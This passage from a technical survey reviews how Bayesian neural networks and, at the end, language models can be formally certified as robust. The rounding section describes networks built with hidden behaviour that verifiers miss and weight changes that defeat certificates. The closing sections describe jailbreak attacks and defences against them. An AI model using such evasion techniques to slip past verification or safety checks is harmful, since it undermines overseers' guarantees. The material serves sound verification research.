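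Wicker and colleagues also tested the method on larger images, using chest X-rays that a network classifies as normal or as showing pneumonia. The lower bounds fell sharply as the resolution rose from 28 by 28 pixels to 224 by 224. They were still above zero at 128 by 128 (16,384 input values), but certifying a decision between two classes requires a bound above 0.5. At 224 by 224, the method could not show that the model stays unsure about unfamiliar images, even though "unsure" meant only that neither class had a probability of 0.8 or more.

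Depth causes similar difficulties. After ordinary training on digits, the proven values of P_safe at a radius of 0.001 were above 0.7 for every network with one hidden layer, however wide, but much lower for deeper networks. With robust training, the values at a radius of 0.03 began to fall only when wide networks reached three layers.

Wicker and colleagues suggest improving the method by dividing the weight space more finely where the weights vary most and by splitting undecided cases into smaller ones. Both changes would sharply increase computing time. Adams and colleagues instead bound the averages layer by layer, without weight boxes.

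## Tighter proofs by averaging layer by layer and by duality

The weight-box method bounds each box by its worst network, although the decision depends only on the average over networks. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and its weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.1. The sum has mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A box that extends 3 standard deviations in each direction includes weights as low as −0.25, so the lower bound on the sum is −25. This bound applies to the whole box even though the probability that all 100 weights are that low at once is about 10⁻²⁸⁷.

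Two methods avoid much of this waste. BNN-DP, by Adams and colleagues, averages over the weights of one layer at a time. DP stands for dynamic programming, which means solving a problem in stages. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) adapts Lagrangian duality, which bounds the solution of a hard optimisation problem by solving easier ones.

### The backward recursion in BNN-DP

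Take a network with K hidden layers. Let W_k be the weights and biases that lead out of layer k, where layer 0 is the input, and let s be the softmax for classification or no change for regression. BNN-DP starts with the last set of weights:

V_K(z) = E[ s(W_K z) ]

This value function gives the average final output if the last hidden layer outputs z. The method then works backwards:

V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k( ReLU(W_{k−1} z) ) ]

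Each step averages over one layer's weights. After the last step, V₀(x) is the average output for input x, and this average determines the decision.

The recursion is exact, but only if the posterior treats the weights of different layers as independent. Suppose a network outputs w₂w₁x, and each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the weights are independent, the average output is 0. If they always have the same sign, the output is always x. The recursion returns 0 in both cases, because it averages w₂ without regard to w₁. Most variational posteriors satisfy the condition, and BNN-DP also allows correlations among the weights that lead into the same unit. When the posterior is a set of sampled networks, layers from different samples can't be mixed, and Adams and colleagues describe the task as bounding a weighted average of ordinary networks.

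The value functions of realistic networks are too complicated to compute exactly, so BNN-DP bounds them from above and below. Averaging an upper bound on V_k over the previous layer's weights gives an upper bound on V_{k−1}, and the same holds for lower bounds. The bounds therefore stay valid back to the input.

### One hidden unit by hand

Suppose a network has one input x between 1 and 2 and one hidden unit. The unit's weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and its bias is fixed at −1. The output weight has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5.

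Once the hidden unit's output z is known, the average final output is 2z, so V₁(z) = 2z. The next step is to average z. Before ReLU, the unit's value is Gaussian with mean μ = x − 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5x. ReLU turns every negative value into 0, which produces a rectified Gaussian. Its mean has a closed form:

g(μ, σ) = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the density of a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function.

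| x | μ | σ | Average after ReLU | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.399 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.613 | 1.227 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 2.167 |

(A network that used the average weights would output 0 at x = 1, so one can't simply replace the posterior with its mean.)

Adams and colleagues prove that this average is a convex function of the input, which means that its graph curves upwards. Any tangent therefore lies below the graph, and a straight line between two of its points lies above it. The tangent at x = 1.5 and the line between the two ends give

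0.613 + 0.907(x − 1.5) ≤ g ≤ 0.199 + 0.884(x − 1)

Doubling these shows that the average output stays between 0.319 and 2.167 for every x in T. The true range is 0.399 to 2.167.

A single weight box that extends 3 standard deviations does much worse. The hidden weight can be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5 and the output weight from 0.5 to 3.5, so the output range is 0 to 14. That range doesn't account for the networks outside the box.

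The upper bound is harder to find with many inputs, because a convex function has its maximum at a corner of T, and for an image with 784 pixels T has 2^784 corners. BNN-DP avoids checking them by bounding g as a function of just μ and σ, and then bounding σ by a linear function of the input. This is fast but gives a looser bound. Adams and colleagues handle activation functions other than ReLU by bounding them above and below with piecewise linear functions.

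### Piecewise bounds and unbounded weights

Another problem in deeper networks is that a straight-line upper bound on g can be loose. Suppose the hidden unit in the example is in a second hidden layer, so its input is the output of an earlier unit. With Gaussian weights, that input can be any number from 0 upwards. A straight line that stays above g over this range must be at least 1.00 at an input of 1, where g is only 0.199.

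BNN-DP therefore divides the possible values of a layer into regions, usually the inside and outside of a box that contains most of the probability, and gives each region its own linear bounds. Averaging these bounds requires each region's probability and its contribution to the mean, both of which the method can calculate or bound for a Gaussian.

The outer region is infinite, but it contributes little because a Gaussian's density falls much faster than a linear function grows. For a standard normal variable, values above 4 add only 0.00013 to the mean. BNN-DP can therefore give finite bounds for regression over the full posterior, which the weight-box method can't do unless the outputs are limited.

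Anyone who implements the method should correct three printed formulas:

- The box is supposed to contain most of the probability for every possible input to the layer, so it should run from the smallest lower end to the largest upper end. The paper prints the largest lower end and the smallest upper end.
- The formula for a bounded region includes the same expectation twice with opposite signs, so the two terms cancel.
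- The upper bound for an infinite region is half the mean plus about 0.4 standard deviations. If the mean is positive, this is valid only for a region that starts at or above the mean. For a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and a region that starts at 0, the formula gives 5.4, but the correct value is about 10.

The code is public, so it is possible to check whether these errors affect the software too.

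### The softmax

For classification, BNN-DP divides the space of final scores into regions. It multiplies the lowest softmax value in each region by the region's probability and adds up the results. This resembles the weight-box method, but with one dimension per class instead of one per weight. With ten classes and a fixed last hidden layer, a box of 3 standard deviations in each direction contains 0.9973¹⁰, or about 97%, of the probability, while a box of the same width around 100,000 weights contains almost none.

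One box of scores can be enough for a proof. Suppose the scores fall inside it with probability at least P for every input in T, and let L and U be its lower and upper ends for each class. Inside the box, the right class c leads class j in probability by at least

( exp(L_c) − exp(U_j) ) / Σ exp(U_l)

as long as the numerator is positive, where the sum covers all classes. Outside the box, c can trail by at most 1. The averaged probability of c is therefore at least as high as that of j if

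exp(L_c) − exp(U_j) ≥ (1/P − 1) Σ exp(U_l)

For example, suppose the correct class scores between 2 and 3 and its only rival scores between 0 and 1. The left side is 4.67. With P = 0.97 the right side is 0.71, so the proof succeeds, as it would for any P above 0.83.

Running time grows only polynomially with the number of layers and units, but exponentially with the number of units if the method also splits the boxes. Adams and colleagues report that two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all their experiments.

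### The functional Lagrangian method

Berrada and colleagues state their specifications as conditions on the distribution of a network's outputs. For robust classification with correct class i, the condition is

E[ softmax_j(y) − softmax_i(y) ] ≤ 0 for every other class j and every x in T

where y is the list of scores. This is the difference test for averaged probabilities. (The paper prints the two classes the other way round, which would require the right class never to be ahead.)

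To prove the condition, the method computes an upper bound on the left side. Let a be the value of a hidden layer and F(a) the average final quantity once a is known. For any function λ,

max over x of E[F(a)] ≤ max over x of E[λ(a)] + max over a of ( F(a) − λ(a) )

The proof adds and subtracts λ(a) inside the expectation and uses the fact that an average never exceeds a maximum. The function λ is called a multiplier. Standard Lagrangian duality uses linear multipliers, while this method allows any function, hence the name "functional Lagrangian". A deeper network has one multiplier per layer and an extra term for each.

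Every choice of the multipliers λ gives a valid bound (weak duality). A poor choice only makes the bound loose, so the software can search for good multipliers by gradient descent and stop at any time. At the end, it must compute the bound exactly or overestimate it.

The network with one hidden unit shows how much the choice matters. If we cut off its hidden weight at 3 standard deviations, the unit's value a before ReLU lies between −2 and 4. The average output for a given a is F(a) = 2 ReLU(a). With a linear multiplier λ(a) = θa, the first term is largest at x = 2, where it equals θ, and the second term is the larger of 2θ and 8 − 4θ.

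| θ | First term | Second term | Upper bound on the average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4/3 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The best linear multiplier gives a bound of 4, while the true maximum is about 2.16. The multiplier λ(a) = 2 ReLU(a) would make the second term zero and the bound exact.

Berrada and colleagues prove that exact multipliers exist for any specification that is an average, as this one is. Each multiplier is the average of the next layer's multiplier, which is the same recursion that defines the value functions in BNN-DP. BNN-DP bounds these functions with piecewise linear ones and averages the result. In most of their experiments, Berrada and colleagues instead approximate them with linear multipliers and add the worst error at each layer, which can come from a very improbable combination of values.

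More flexible multipliers can give tighter guarantees. One test used a fixed network and random image noise, with limits on the noise's size and on how often large values occur. Linear multipliers can use only the mean of such noise. Adding an exponential term, which also reflects how rare large values are, raised the guaranteed AUC for detecting unfamiliar images from 5.6% to 23.2%. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%.

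### What a truncated posterior leaves out

The functional Lagrangian method requires every layer's values to be bounded. Without bounds, a linear multiplier fails in the example for every θ. If θ is below 2, the error F(a) − θa grows without limit as a rises, and if θ is above 0, it grows without limit as a falls. For Gaussian posteriors, Berrada and colleagues therefore cut off each weight at 3 standard deviations from its mean.

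Adams and colleagues object that this ignores most of the posterior. In a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, they say, the method examines only 0.1% of it. Such a network with one input and one output has 2,497 weights and biases, and the probability that all of them lie within 3 standard deviations is

0.9973^2497 ≈ 0.001

The figure is correct, but it can make the excluded networks seem more different than they are. On average, a network drawn from the full posterior has about seven weights outside the limits, and most of these are only just outside. Leaving those networks out may hardly change the average prediction. Still, nobody has proved this, and a bound that covers 0.1% of the posterior proves almost nothing about the rest.

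There are two ways to close the gap. An engineer can use the truncated posterior in the deployed system as well, so that the certificate applies to the model that runs. Adams and colleagues mention 2021 work by Lechner and colleagues that truncates the posterior to make a network safe by design. Alternatively, the engineer can widen the truncation limits. At 5 standard deviations, the same network keeps 99.9% of its posterior, and a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 64 units (50,890 weights and biases) keeps 97%. Assuming the worst case for the rest then loosens the bound only slightly, at least for class probabilities.

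Some posteriors, such as those from dropout, need no truncation. Dropout switches off random units, so each weight is either its trained value or zero. For a dropout network with about half a million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, Berrada and colleagues guaranteed an AUC of 29.5% for detecting unfamiliar images at a radius of 0.001. Bound propagation alone guaranteed 0%. Attacks reduced the AUC to 67.4%, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%.

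### How the two methods compare

Adams and colleagues tested both methods on the same Bayesian networks. In regression, they measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average output, where a smaller gap is better. These are averages over 100 test inputs for a data set on a robot arm with eight links:

| Hidden layers of 256 units | Radius | BNN-DP | Functional Lagrangian, 3 standard deviations | Functional Lagrangian, 5 standard deviations |
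|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.040 | 24.7 | 45.4 |
| Two | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,715.9 | 9,420.9 |
| Three | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 21,877,545 | 3,441,471 |

Leaving out part of the posterior should make the older method's bounds narrower, yet they are hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times as wide. The worst-case error at each layer is the likely cause, because it grows with the spread of the weights. (In the last row, the narrower truncation has the wider bounds. The paper doesn't explain this.)

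BNN-DP's bounds also widen with depth, and with three hidden layers they are too wide to be useful. The gap between them grows from 0.04 with one hidden layer to 69.5 with three, a factor of more than 1,700, even though the radius is a twentieth as large.

For classifiers, the tests measured the largest radius within which the decision provably stays the same:

| Network | BNN-DP | Functional Lagrangian, 3 standard deviations | Functional Lagrangian, 5 standard deviations |
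|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 | 0.0090 |
| MNIST, two layers of 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| MNIST, three layers of 256 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Clothing, one convolutional layer and one layer of 64 | 0.00065 | 0.00122 | 0.00112 |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00021 | 0.00019 |

BNN-DP certifies larger radii for the fully connected networks, and its guarantee covers the whole posterior. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius of 0.0150 is almost four steps on the 8-bit scale of 0 to 255. On that scale, the radius for three layers is less than half a step, too small to include any other 8-bit image.

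For the convolutional networks, the older method certifies radii up to almost twice as large, though all these radii are a third of a step or less. Adams and colleagues attribute this lead to the older method examining a smaller share of the posterior as networks grow. That can't be the whole explanation, because the older method also leads at 5 standard deviations, where it would examine more than half of the posterior even for a network with a million Gaussian weights.

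On MNIST, BNN-DP took 15 seconds on average, compared with 805 seconds for the functional Lagrangian at 3 standard deviations. The difference comes mainly from the softmax, which the functional Lagrangian method solves exactly, using up to 3^d calculations for d classes. That is up to 59,049 calculations for ten classes, and 1,000 classes would be infeasible without a shortcut. For regression, which has no softmax, BNN-DP was slower on the robot arm data, at 13 seconds against about 8. The paper reports that BNN-DP was around three orders of magnitude faster on the clothing images, but its averages of 22 and 760 seconds give a factor of about 35.

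The functional Lagrangian still improved on earlier methods. Berrada and colleagues tested it on 500 MNIST digits, using the networks from the 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues with the weight distributions truncated at 3 standard deviations. For one hidden layer of 512 units and a radius of 0.025, it proved the decision correct for 74.6% of the digits, compared with 60.2% for linear bound propagation. The gain was smaller for two layers of 1,024 units, from 39.4% to 42.4% at a radius of 0.001. Each proof took almost nine minutes longer. These networks have very narrow posteriors, so the gain probably comes more from better bounds on the effect of the input than from averaging over the weights.

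### Gaussian processes

The averaging problem disappears for regression with a Gaussian process, because the posterior mean has a closed form:

mean(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The kernel k measures how similar x is to each training input xᵢ, and the coefficients αᵢ are computed from the training data. Under squared loss, this mean is the decision, so a verifier only has to bound an ordinary function over T.

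Bounding the mean tightly over T can still take some work. Suppose there are two training inputs, 0 and 2, both coefficients are 1, and the kernel is exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2). Over T = [0.5, 1], bounding the two terms separately gives a range of 0.93 to 1.49 for the mean. But one term falls by about as much as the other rises, so the mean stays between 1.207 and 1.213. Dividing T into smaller intervals brings the bounds closer to this range.

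Two-class problems are also simpler if the posterior of the score is Gaussian and the function that turns scores into probabilities is symmetric, as the usual ones are. The more probable class then depends only on the sign of the mean score. Adams and colleagues point out that these techniques don't apply directly to Bayesian neural networks, whose outputs are generally not Gaussian even if their weights are.

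*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) could help prove decision robustness. It approximates a Bayesian network's output distribution by a mixture of Gaussians and bounds the Wasserstein distance between them by adding up the error layer by layer. The means of two distributions can't differ by more than this distance. If the mixture has a mean of 40 megapascals and the distance is at most 2, the network's mean lies between 38 and 42. But the bound applies only to given inputs, so a proof of decision robustness would also have to cover all the inputs between them.

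### Work since 2024

No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give a sound bound on the average of a Gaussian posterior that holds across a whole input region. Recent work has mostly turned to other guarantees. For example, the 2026 smoothing method of Figueiredo and colleagues, who include BNN-DP co-author Luca Laurenti, accepts Bayesian networks but certifies the smoothed predictor instead of the posterior average. They present smoothing as a scalable alternative to formal verification, which they say often takes too much computation to be practical.

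Tests by Zhang and colleagues also point to BNN-DP's limits. Their score for a classifier ranges from −1 to 1. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, BNN-DP's upper and lower bounds on the average score were 1.572 apart. The upper bound was therefore at least 0.572, which is too high to rule out a wrong decision.

The largest fully connected digit classifier in the BNN-DP tests has about 407,000 weights and biases, and the largest dropout network that Berrada and colleagues certified has about half a million. Verifiers for networks with fixed weights have handled an image classifier with 138 million.

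## From a certificate to a claim that a system is safe

A certificate of decision robustness proves that the decision is in S for every x in T. Getting from there to "the system acts safely" takes six more premises:

1. T contains every input that the system will receive.
2. Every decision in S is safe in the world.
3. The system uses the decision rule that the proof covers.
4. The system uses the predictor that the proof covers.
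5. Rounding in the system's arithmetic does not change the decision.
6. A sequence of safe decisions is itself safe.

The proof supports none of these, so the system's builders have to establish them in other ways. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, worry that users will skip this work. They argue that the word "guaranteed" leads people to expect more than a certificate provides, and that the result may be "security theater". They accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but expect misplaced confidence to draw attention away from other defences.

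### Inputs outside the region

Most published certificates use a small distance ball, and Cullen and colleagues point out that such balls are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images. If a photograph of a road sign shifts sideways by one pixel, a pixel value where a dark edge meets a light background can easily change by 100 steps out of 255, but a radius of 2/255 allows a change of only two steps.

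The input region T doesn't have to be a ball. To cover rotations, an engineer can treat the angle as the input and add a first step that rotates the photograph by that angle. If T is the interval from −5 to 5 degrees, a proof covers every angle in that interval, but only for that one photograph. It does not cover fog, another street or a kind of sign missing from the training data.

Computing a new certificate around each image the system receives doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker may already have altered the image. As with the relative condition described earlier, the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, and that answer may be the attacker's. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. They also warn that certificates can help attackers search for weak points, so only trusted users should see them.

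A global certificate is meant to cover all inputs. The simplest version would require any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get the same class. No useful classifier can meet this requirement, because there are always pairs of inputs close together on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The usual solution is to let the classifier abstain, and to require two nearby inputs to get the same class unless it abstains on at least one.

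A Lipschitz constant makes a global certificate possible, one that holds for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the top class's lead can change by at most K times the distance between two inputs, and the classifier abstains whenever the lead is Kε or less. With K = 10 and ε = 0.1, it answers only if the lead is above 1. The same class then leads at every input within 0.1, so the classifier either gives the same answer there or abstains. But the certificate doesn't show that the answers are right, and a classifier that always abstained would satisfy it.

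Li and colleagues describe the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program, which generates random examples of a given class. They then estimate how often such an example has a failure nearby, with a margin of error and a confidence level. So that ordinary networks can pass the test, they also tolerate a small rate of failures within the ball around each example. An attacker could exploit those failures. How well the estimate applies to real inputs depends on how closely the program's examples resemble them.

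Local certificates therefore give the strongest guarantee but cover the fewest inputs. They suit a system whose inputs engineers can limit in advance, such as a controller that reads four sensors with known ranges. For a camera on a public road, the first premise remains an assumption because nobody can list the inputs that will occur.

### Safe sets built from labels

Researchers usually derive S from the labels of a test set. If an annotator labelled a stop sign as a speed limit, the right-class set contains the wrong answer. A model that repeats the annotator's mistake throughout the ball then passes the test, and one that recognises the stop sign fails.

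In operation there are no labels, so a system can check only that its decision doesn't change, and wrong decisions can pass this check. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports results for several classifiers, including one for particle-physics data with an accuracy of 71.91%. A Lipschitz check certified 82.88% of 500,000 test points as stable for this classifier, but only 62.69% of all the points were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in four certified points was misclassified.

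S can be derived from a safety requirement instead of from labels. For example, an ACAS Xu rule forbids advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This rule doesn't depend on an annotator, and aviation experts can examine it, but they still have to judge whether each of the four permitted turns is safe in that situation.

Even a correct label may not be enough to make a system safe. A car's classifier can label a 50 km/h sign correctly, and the car can still hit a pedestrian by driving at 50. The certificate covers only the classification of the sign, while safety also depends on how the rest of the car uses the label.

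### A different decision rule

A new loss can change the decision, as we saw earlier, and so can software added after the proof. Suppose a car acts on its classifier's answer only if the probability is at least 0.9, and otherwise hands control to the driver. The probability of "stop" ranges from 0.85 to 0.95 over T. A verifier can prove that the decision is always "stop", but the car will stop for some of these images and hand over control for others, which is dangerous if the driver is asleep.

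Some additions leave the proof valid. If the added software uses only the model's decision, it is enough to check that every decision in S leads to a safe action. For example, the software might take a vote over ten camera images. If all ten images lie in regions where the decision is provably "stop", all ten votes are for "stop". An override that can only replace the decision with an action known to be safe is also harmless.

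In the handover example, an engineer could prove that the probability of "stop" never falls below 0.9, or could add "hand over" to the list of outputs and decide whether it belongs in the safe set S.

### A finite sample of networks

The proofs for Gaussian posteriors concern an exact average over infinitely many networks. A working system averages M sampled networks instead. Let p(x) be the exact averaged probability of one class at input x, and let p_M(x) be the average over M independently drawn networks. Each network's probability lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

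Prob( |p_M(x) − p(x)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Mt²)

For t = 0.1, the right side is 0.27 if M = 100 and about 4 in a billion if M = 1,000. If M = 10, it is above 1, so it sets no limit.

If a two-class model provably gives the right class at least 0.61 throughout T, the average over 1,000 sampled networks at a given image is almost certain to stay above one half. But the inequality applies only to an image chosen independently of the networks. If the system draws its networks once and keeps them, an attacker can search T for an image on which that sample does badly.

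Adding up the chances of failure for every image in T gives an upper limit on the chance of a failure anywhere in T. The ball around a traffic sign contained about 10 to the power 1,644 images. With this method, 99.9% confidence that the sampled average is within 0.1 of the exact one on all of them requires about 190,000 networks. The method is crude, and far fewer networks may be enough in practice, but the figure of 4 in a billion clearly doesn't apply to the whole region.

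Drawing new networks for every image prevents this search, although an attacker can still try the same image repeatedly. With 100 networks and a margin of 0.1, the inequality only limits the chance of a wrong decision to 13.5% per attempt.

The better solution is to fix the M networks and certify their average directly, as suggested earlier. This also avoids the problem that the inequality above doesn't directly apply to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose successive samples are not independent.

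### Rounding

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In the common 32-bit format, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting first gives 1, as does using the 64-bit format. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that varies with the hardware, the software and the number of images in a batch.

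A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail to hold for the program that runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested missed the behaviour in at least some of these networks.

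Those networks were made to deceive. Murray tested whether rounding errors also matter in ordinary networks, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. The search found cases where the certifier's proofs fail for ordinary 32-bit networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3, a search of the images around each certified test image found no failures.

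The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who can alter the weights in ways that cancel out in exact arithmetic but greatly enlarge the rounding errors. An altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss failures.

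Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball, and to require a correspondingly larger lead. This rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It also certifies fewer inputs, but the loss is smaller if the engineer first measures the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic:

| Data | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified with rounding | With rounding and 64-bit measurements |
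|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images are large relative to the certified radius, which makes the possible rounding error large too. A network with the same design that recognises handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points. There was no loss with 64-bit arithmetic, but the method could certify nothing with 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limitation because many large models run in 16-bit or smaller formats.

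Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it. The theory covers networks with fixed weights and simple activation functions such as ReLU. A Bayesian classifier also has to compute exponentials for the softmax and average the results. Adding up 1,000 probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic can shift their mean by about 0.00006 at most, far too little to overturn a proven lead of 0.001. Rounding errors inside each network would need a separate bound.

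### Sequences of decisions

Suppose a car's heading must stay within 2 degrees of the lane's direction, and a verifier proves that it always does. If the heading is always 1 degree too far to the right, every decision is in S, but after 100 metres the car is about 1.7 metres off course and may have left its lane. The camera's view has also changed by then and may lie outside T.

The guarantee extends to a whole sequence if two conditions hold: T contains no input at which the system has already come to harm, and every safe decision at an input in T leads to another input in T. Each step then starts from an input that the proof covers. In the example, this means choosing a stricter S in which the permitted heading depends on the car's position in the lane. Checking the second condition also requires a model of how each decision affects the world.

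When the response is uncertain, one can instead calculate a probability for the sequence. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues do this in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (2024), for a system in which a Bayesian network predicts the next state and a separate policy chooses the action. They ask how likely the system is to reach a goal within N steps without first entering an unsafe state.

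Their calculation runs backwards from the last step. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. It is 1 if x is in the goal and 0 if x is unsafe. At the last step, it is also 0 for every other state outside the goal. At earlier steps, for safe states outside the goal,

V_k(x) = E[ V_{k+1}(next state) ]

where the average covers both the posterior and random noise. Suppose a robot in cell B reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise hits an obstacle. From cell A it reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise hits an obstacle. With one step left, the value of B is 0.9 and the value of A is 0. With two steps left, the value of A is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

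States are continuous, so the method divides the state space into small cells and finds a lower bound that holds for every state in a cell. It uses weight boxes to bound the network's predictions, as in the single-step case. It counts only the noise within limits that contain 99% of it in each dimension, and treats any noise outside those limits as failure. With four dimensions, each step therefore multiplies the bound by at most 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. A state ten steps from the goal can't have a bound above 0.67, even if the model and the policy are perfect.

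In the tests, a simulated object with a position and a velocity in two dimensions had to navigate around obstacles. In the hardest benchmark, choosing actions to maximise the bound more than quadrupled the number of states with a guarantee, compared with a policy learned only from data, and more than tripled the average guaranteed probability.

These results assume that the network's weights are drawn anew at every step, as though the laws of motion might change from one moment to the next. This assumption could make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose two equally probable networks predict that a vehicle drifts one unit to the left or one unit to the right per step, with walls 50 units away on both sides. If each step uses a new draw, the drifts mostly cancel, and the chance of hitting a wall within 100 steps is less than one in a million. But a real vehicle has one fixed tendency, so if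 either network is right, the vehicle hits a wall at step 50.

Computing time is the other obstacle. Certifying 50 steps for a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units took about six hours on 90 processor cores. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 cells per dimension and 50 steps, four dimensions require 8 million evaluations and eight require more than a trillion.

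### What a language model's certificate would have to specify

A model's size alone no longer prevents certification. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz certificates to networks with billions of parameters. But these networks are specially designed to limit their Lipschitz constants, and *LipNeXt* notes that there is no straightforward way to do this for attention, a central component of language models.

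Today's large language models generally have fixed weights, so there is no posterior to average over. One would still have to specify a decision rule, an input region and a safe set.

The model only produces probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this distribution from the rule that turns it into an output. One rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Another is to extract a verdict such as "allowed" or "refused" from the text. If the system picks tokens at random, as chatbots often do, the same prompt can lead to many responses, and a guarantee has to cover all of them or give the probability that the response is safe.

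Greedy decoding makes the output deterministic, but it doesn't always choose the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally probable, so each full response has probability 0.3. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that response has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses A first, so it can't produce the most probable response, which starts with B. A certificate would therefore have to cover the decoding rule the software uses, which may not minimise any expected loss over whole responses.

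The input region is hard to define for text because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewording it completely can leave its meaning unchanged. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which studies how language models choose among software tools, notes that the tools' text descriptions have no natural radius. It replaces the region with a distribution of realistic tool collections and certifies the probability of a correct choice. In one test, the upper bound on the rate of correct choices stayed below 0.50 even when a suitable tool was always among the options.

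Defining the safe set may be the hardest part. A list of forbidden phrases is precise but misses harmful text that uses other words. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify that a model will not produce a given token or phrase, but their region consists of changes to the training data, not the prompt. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a second model to judge whether a response is safe, so that model's mistakes affect its bound on the risk. *BarrierSteer* (2026) calls a worst-case guarantee for all prompts unrealistic, because safety data are finite and there are far too many possible responses for a learned safety test to be perfect.

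### What researchers have certified so far

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to prove that a large language model's free-form response stays in a safe set for every prompt in a broad region, though several methods prove narrower claims.

One group keeps the prompt fixed, so T is a single point. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible responses and tracks how much probability it has covered. If the responses explored so far satisfy a requirement with a total probability of 0.70 and violate it with 0.05, the true probability of satisfying it must lie between 0.70 and 0.95. The unexplored 0.25 plays the same role as the networks outside the weight boxes. On three safety tasks, the number of prompts *BEAVER* certified as risky was up to 7.6 times the number certified by a sampling-based verifier. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*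 (2026) also keeps the prompt fixed.

The proven bounds on the probability of a safe response can be wide. *Lumos* (2025) reports bounds for ten prompts combined with random jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training. For a language model with three billion parameters, the lower bound averaged 0.39 and the upper bound averaged 0.90.

Other certificates involve random changes to the prompt, much as randomised smoothing adds noise to images. SmoothLLM, an early example, assumes that an attack always fails once a set number of characters has changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, and assumes instead that the attack fails with a certain probability. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies some outputs under random changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, but leaves longer responses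 to future work.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to decision robustness in theory. Its safe set is "refuse", and its region contains every prompt that differs from a harmful one in at most R tokens. The system hides a random selection of tokens, records whether the model refuses, and takes a majority vote over many repetitions. The smallest certified lead of "refuse" over "comply" depends on ρ, the probability that all the changed tokens are hidden.

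The theorem contains an error. It requires the lead to exceed only 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2 − 2ρ, because the changed tokens can lower the share of refusals by up to 1 − ρ and raise the share of compliance by the same amount. In the recommended setting, the model sees 70% of the tokens each time, so a single changed token is visible in 70% of the votes and could decide the outcome. The correct condition therefore can't certify even one change, while the reported average is 14.6 changes. The defence may still work well against known attacks, though without a guarantee. In tests on Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, it reduced the success rate of one strong attack from 84.2% to 1.2%.

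*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026), the best match so far, certifies a gate that decides whether a language model may carry out an action, such as approving a payment, after a software tool has returned a record. The proof does not cover the language model itself. T contains all records that differ from the received one in at most one category and by at most 0.10 in the numerical values. The gate allows the action only if a written policy permits it for every record in T, and otherwise refers it to a person.

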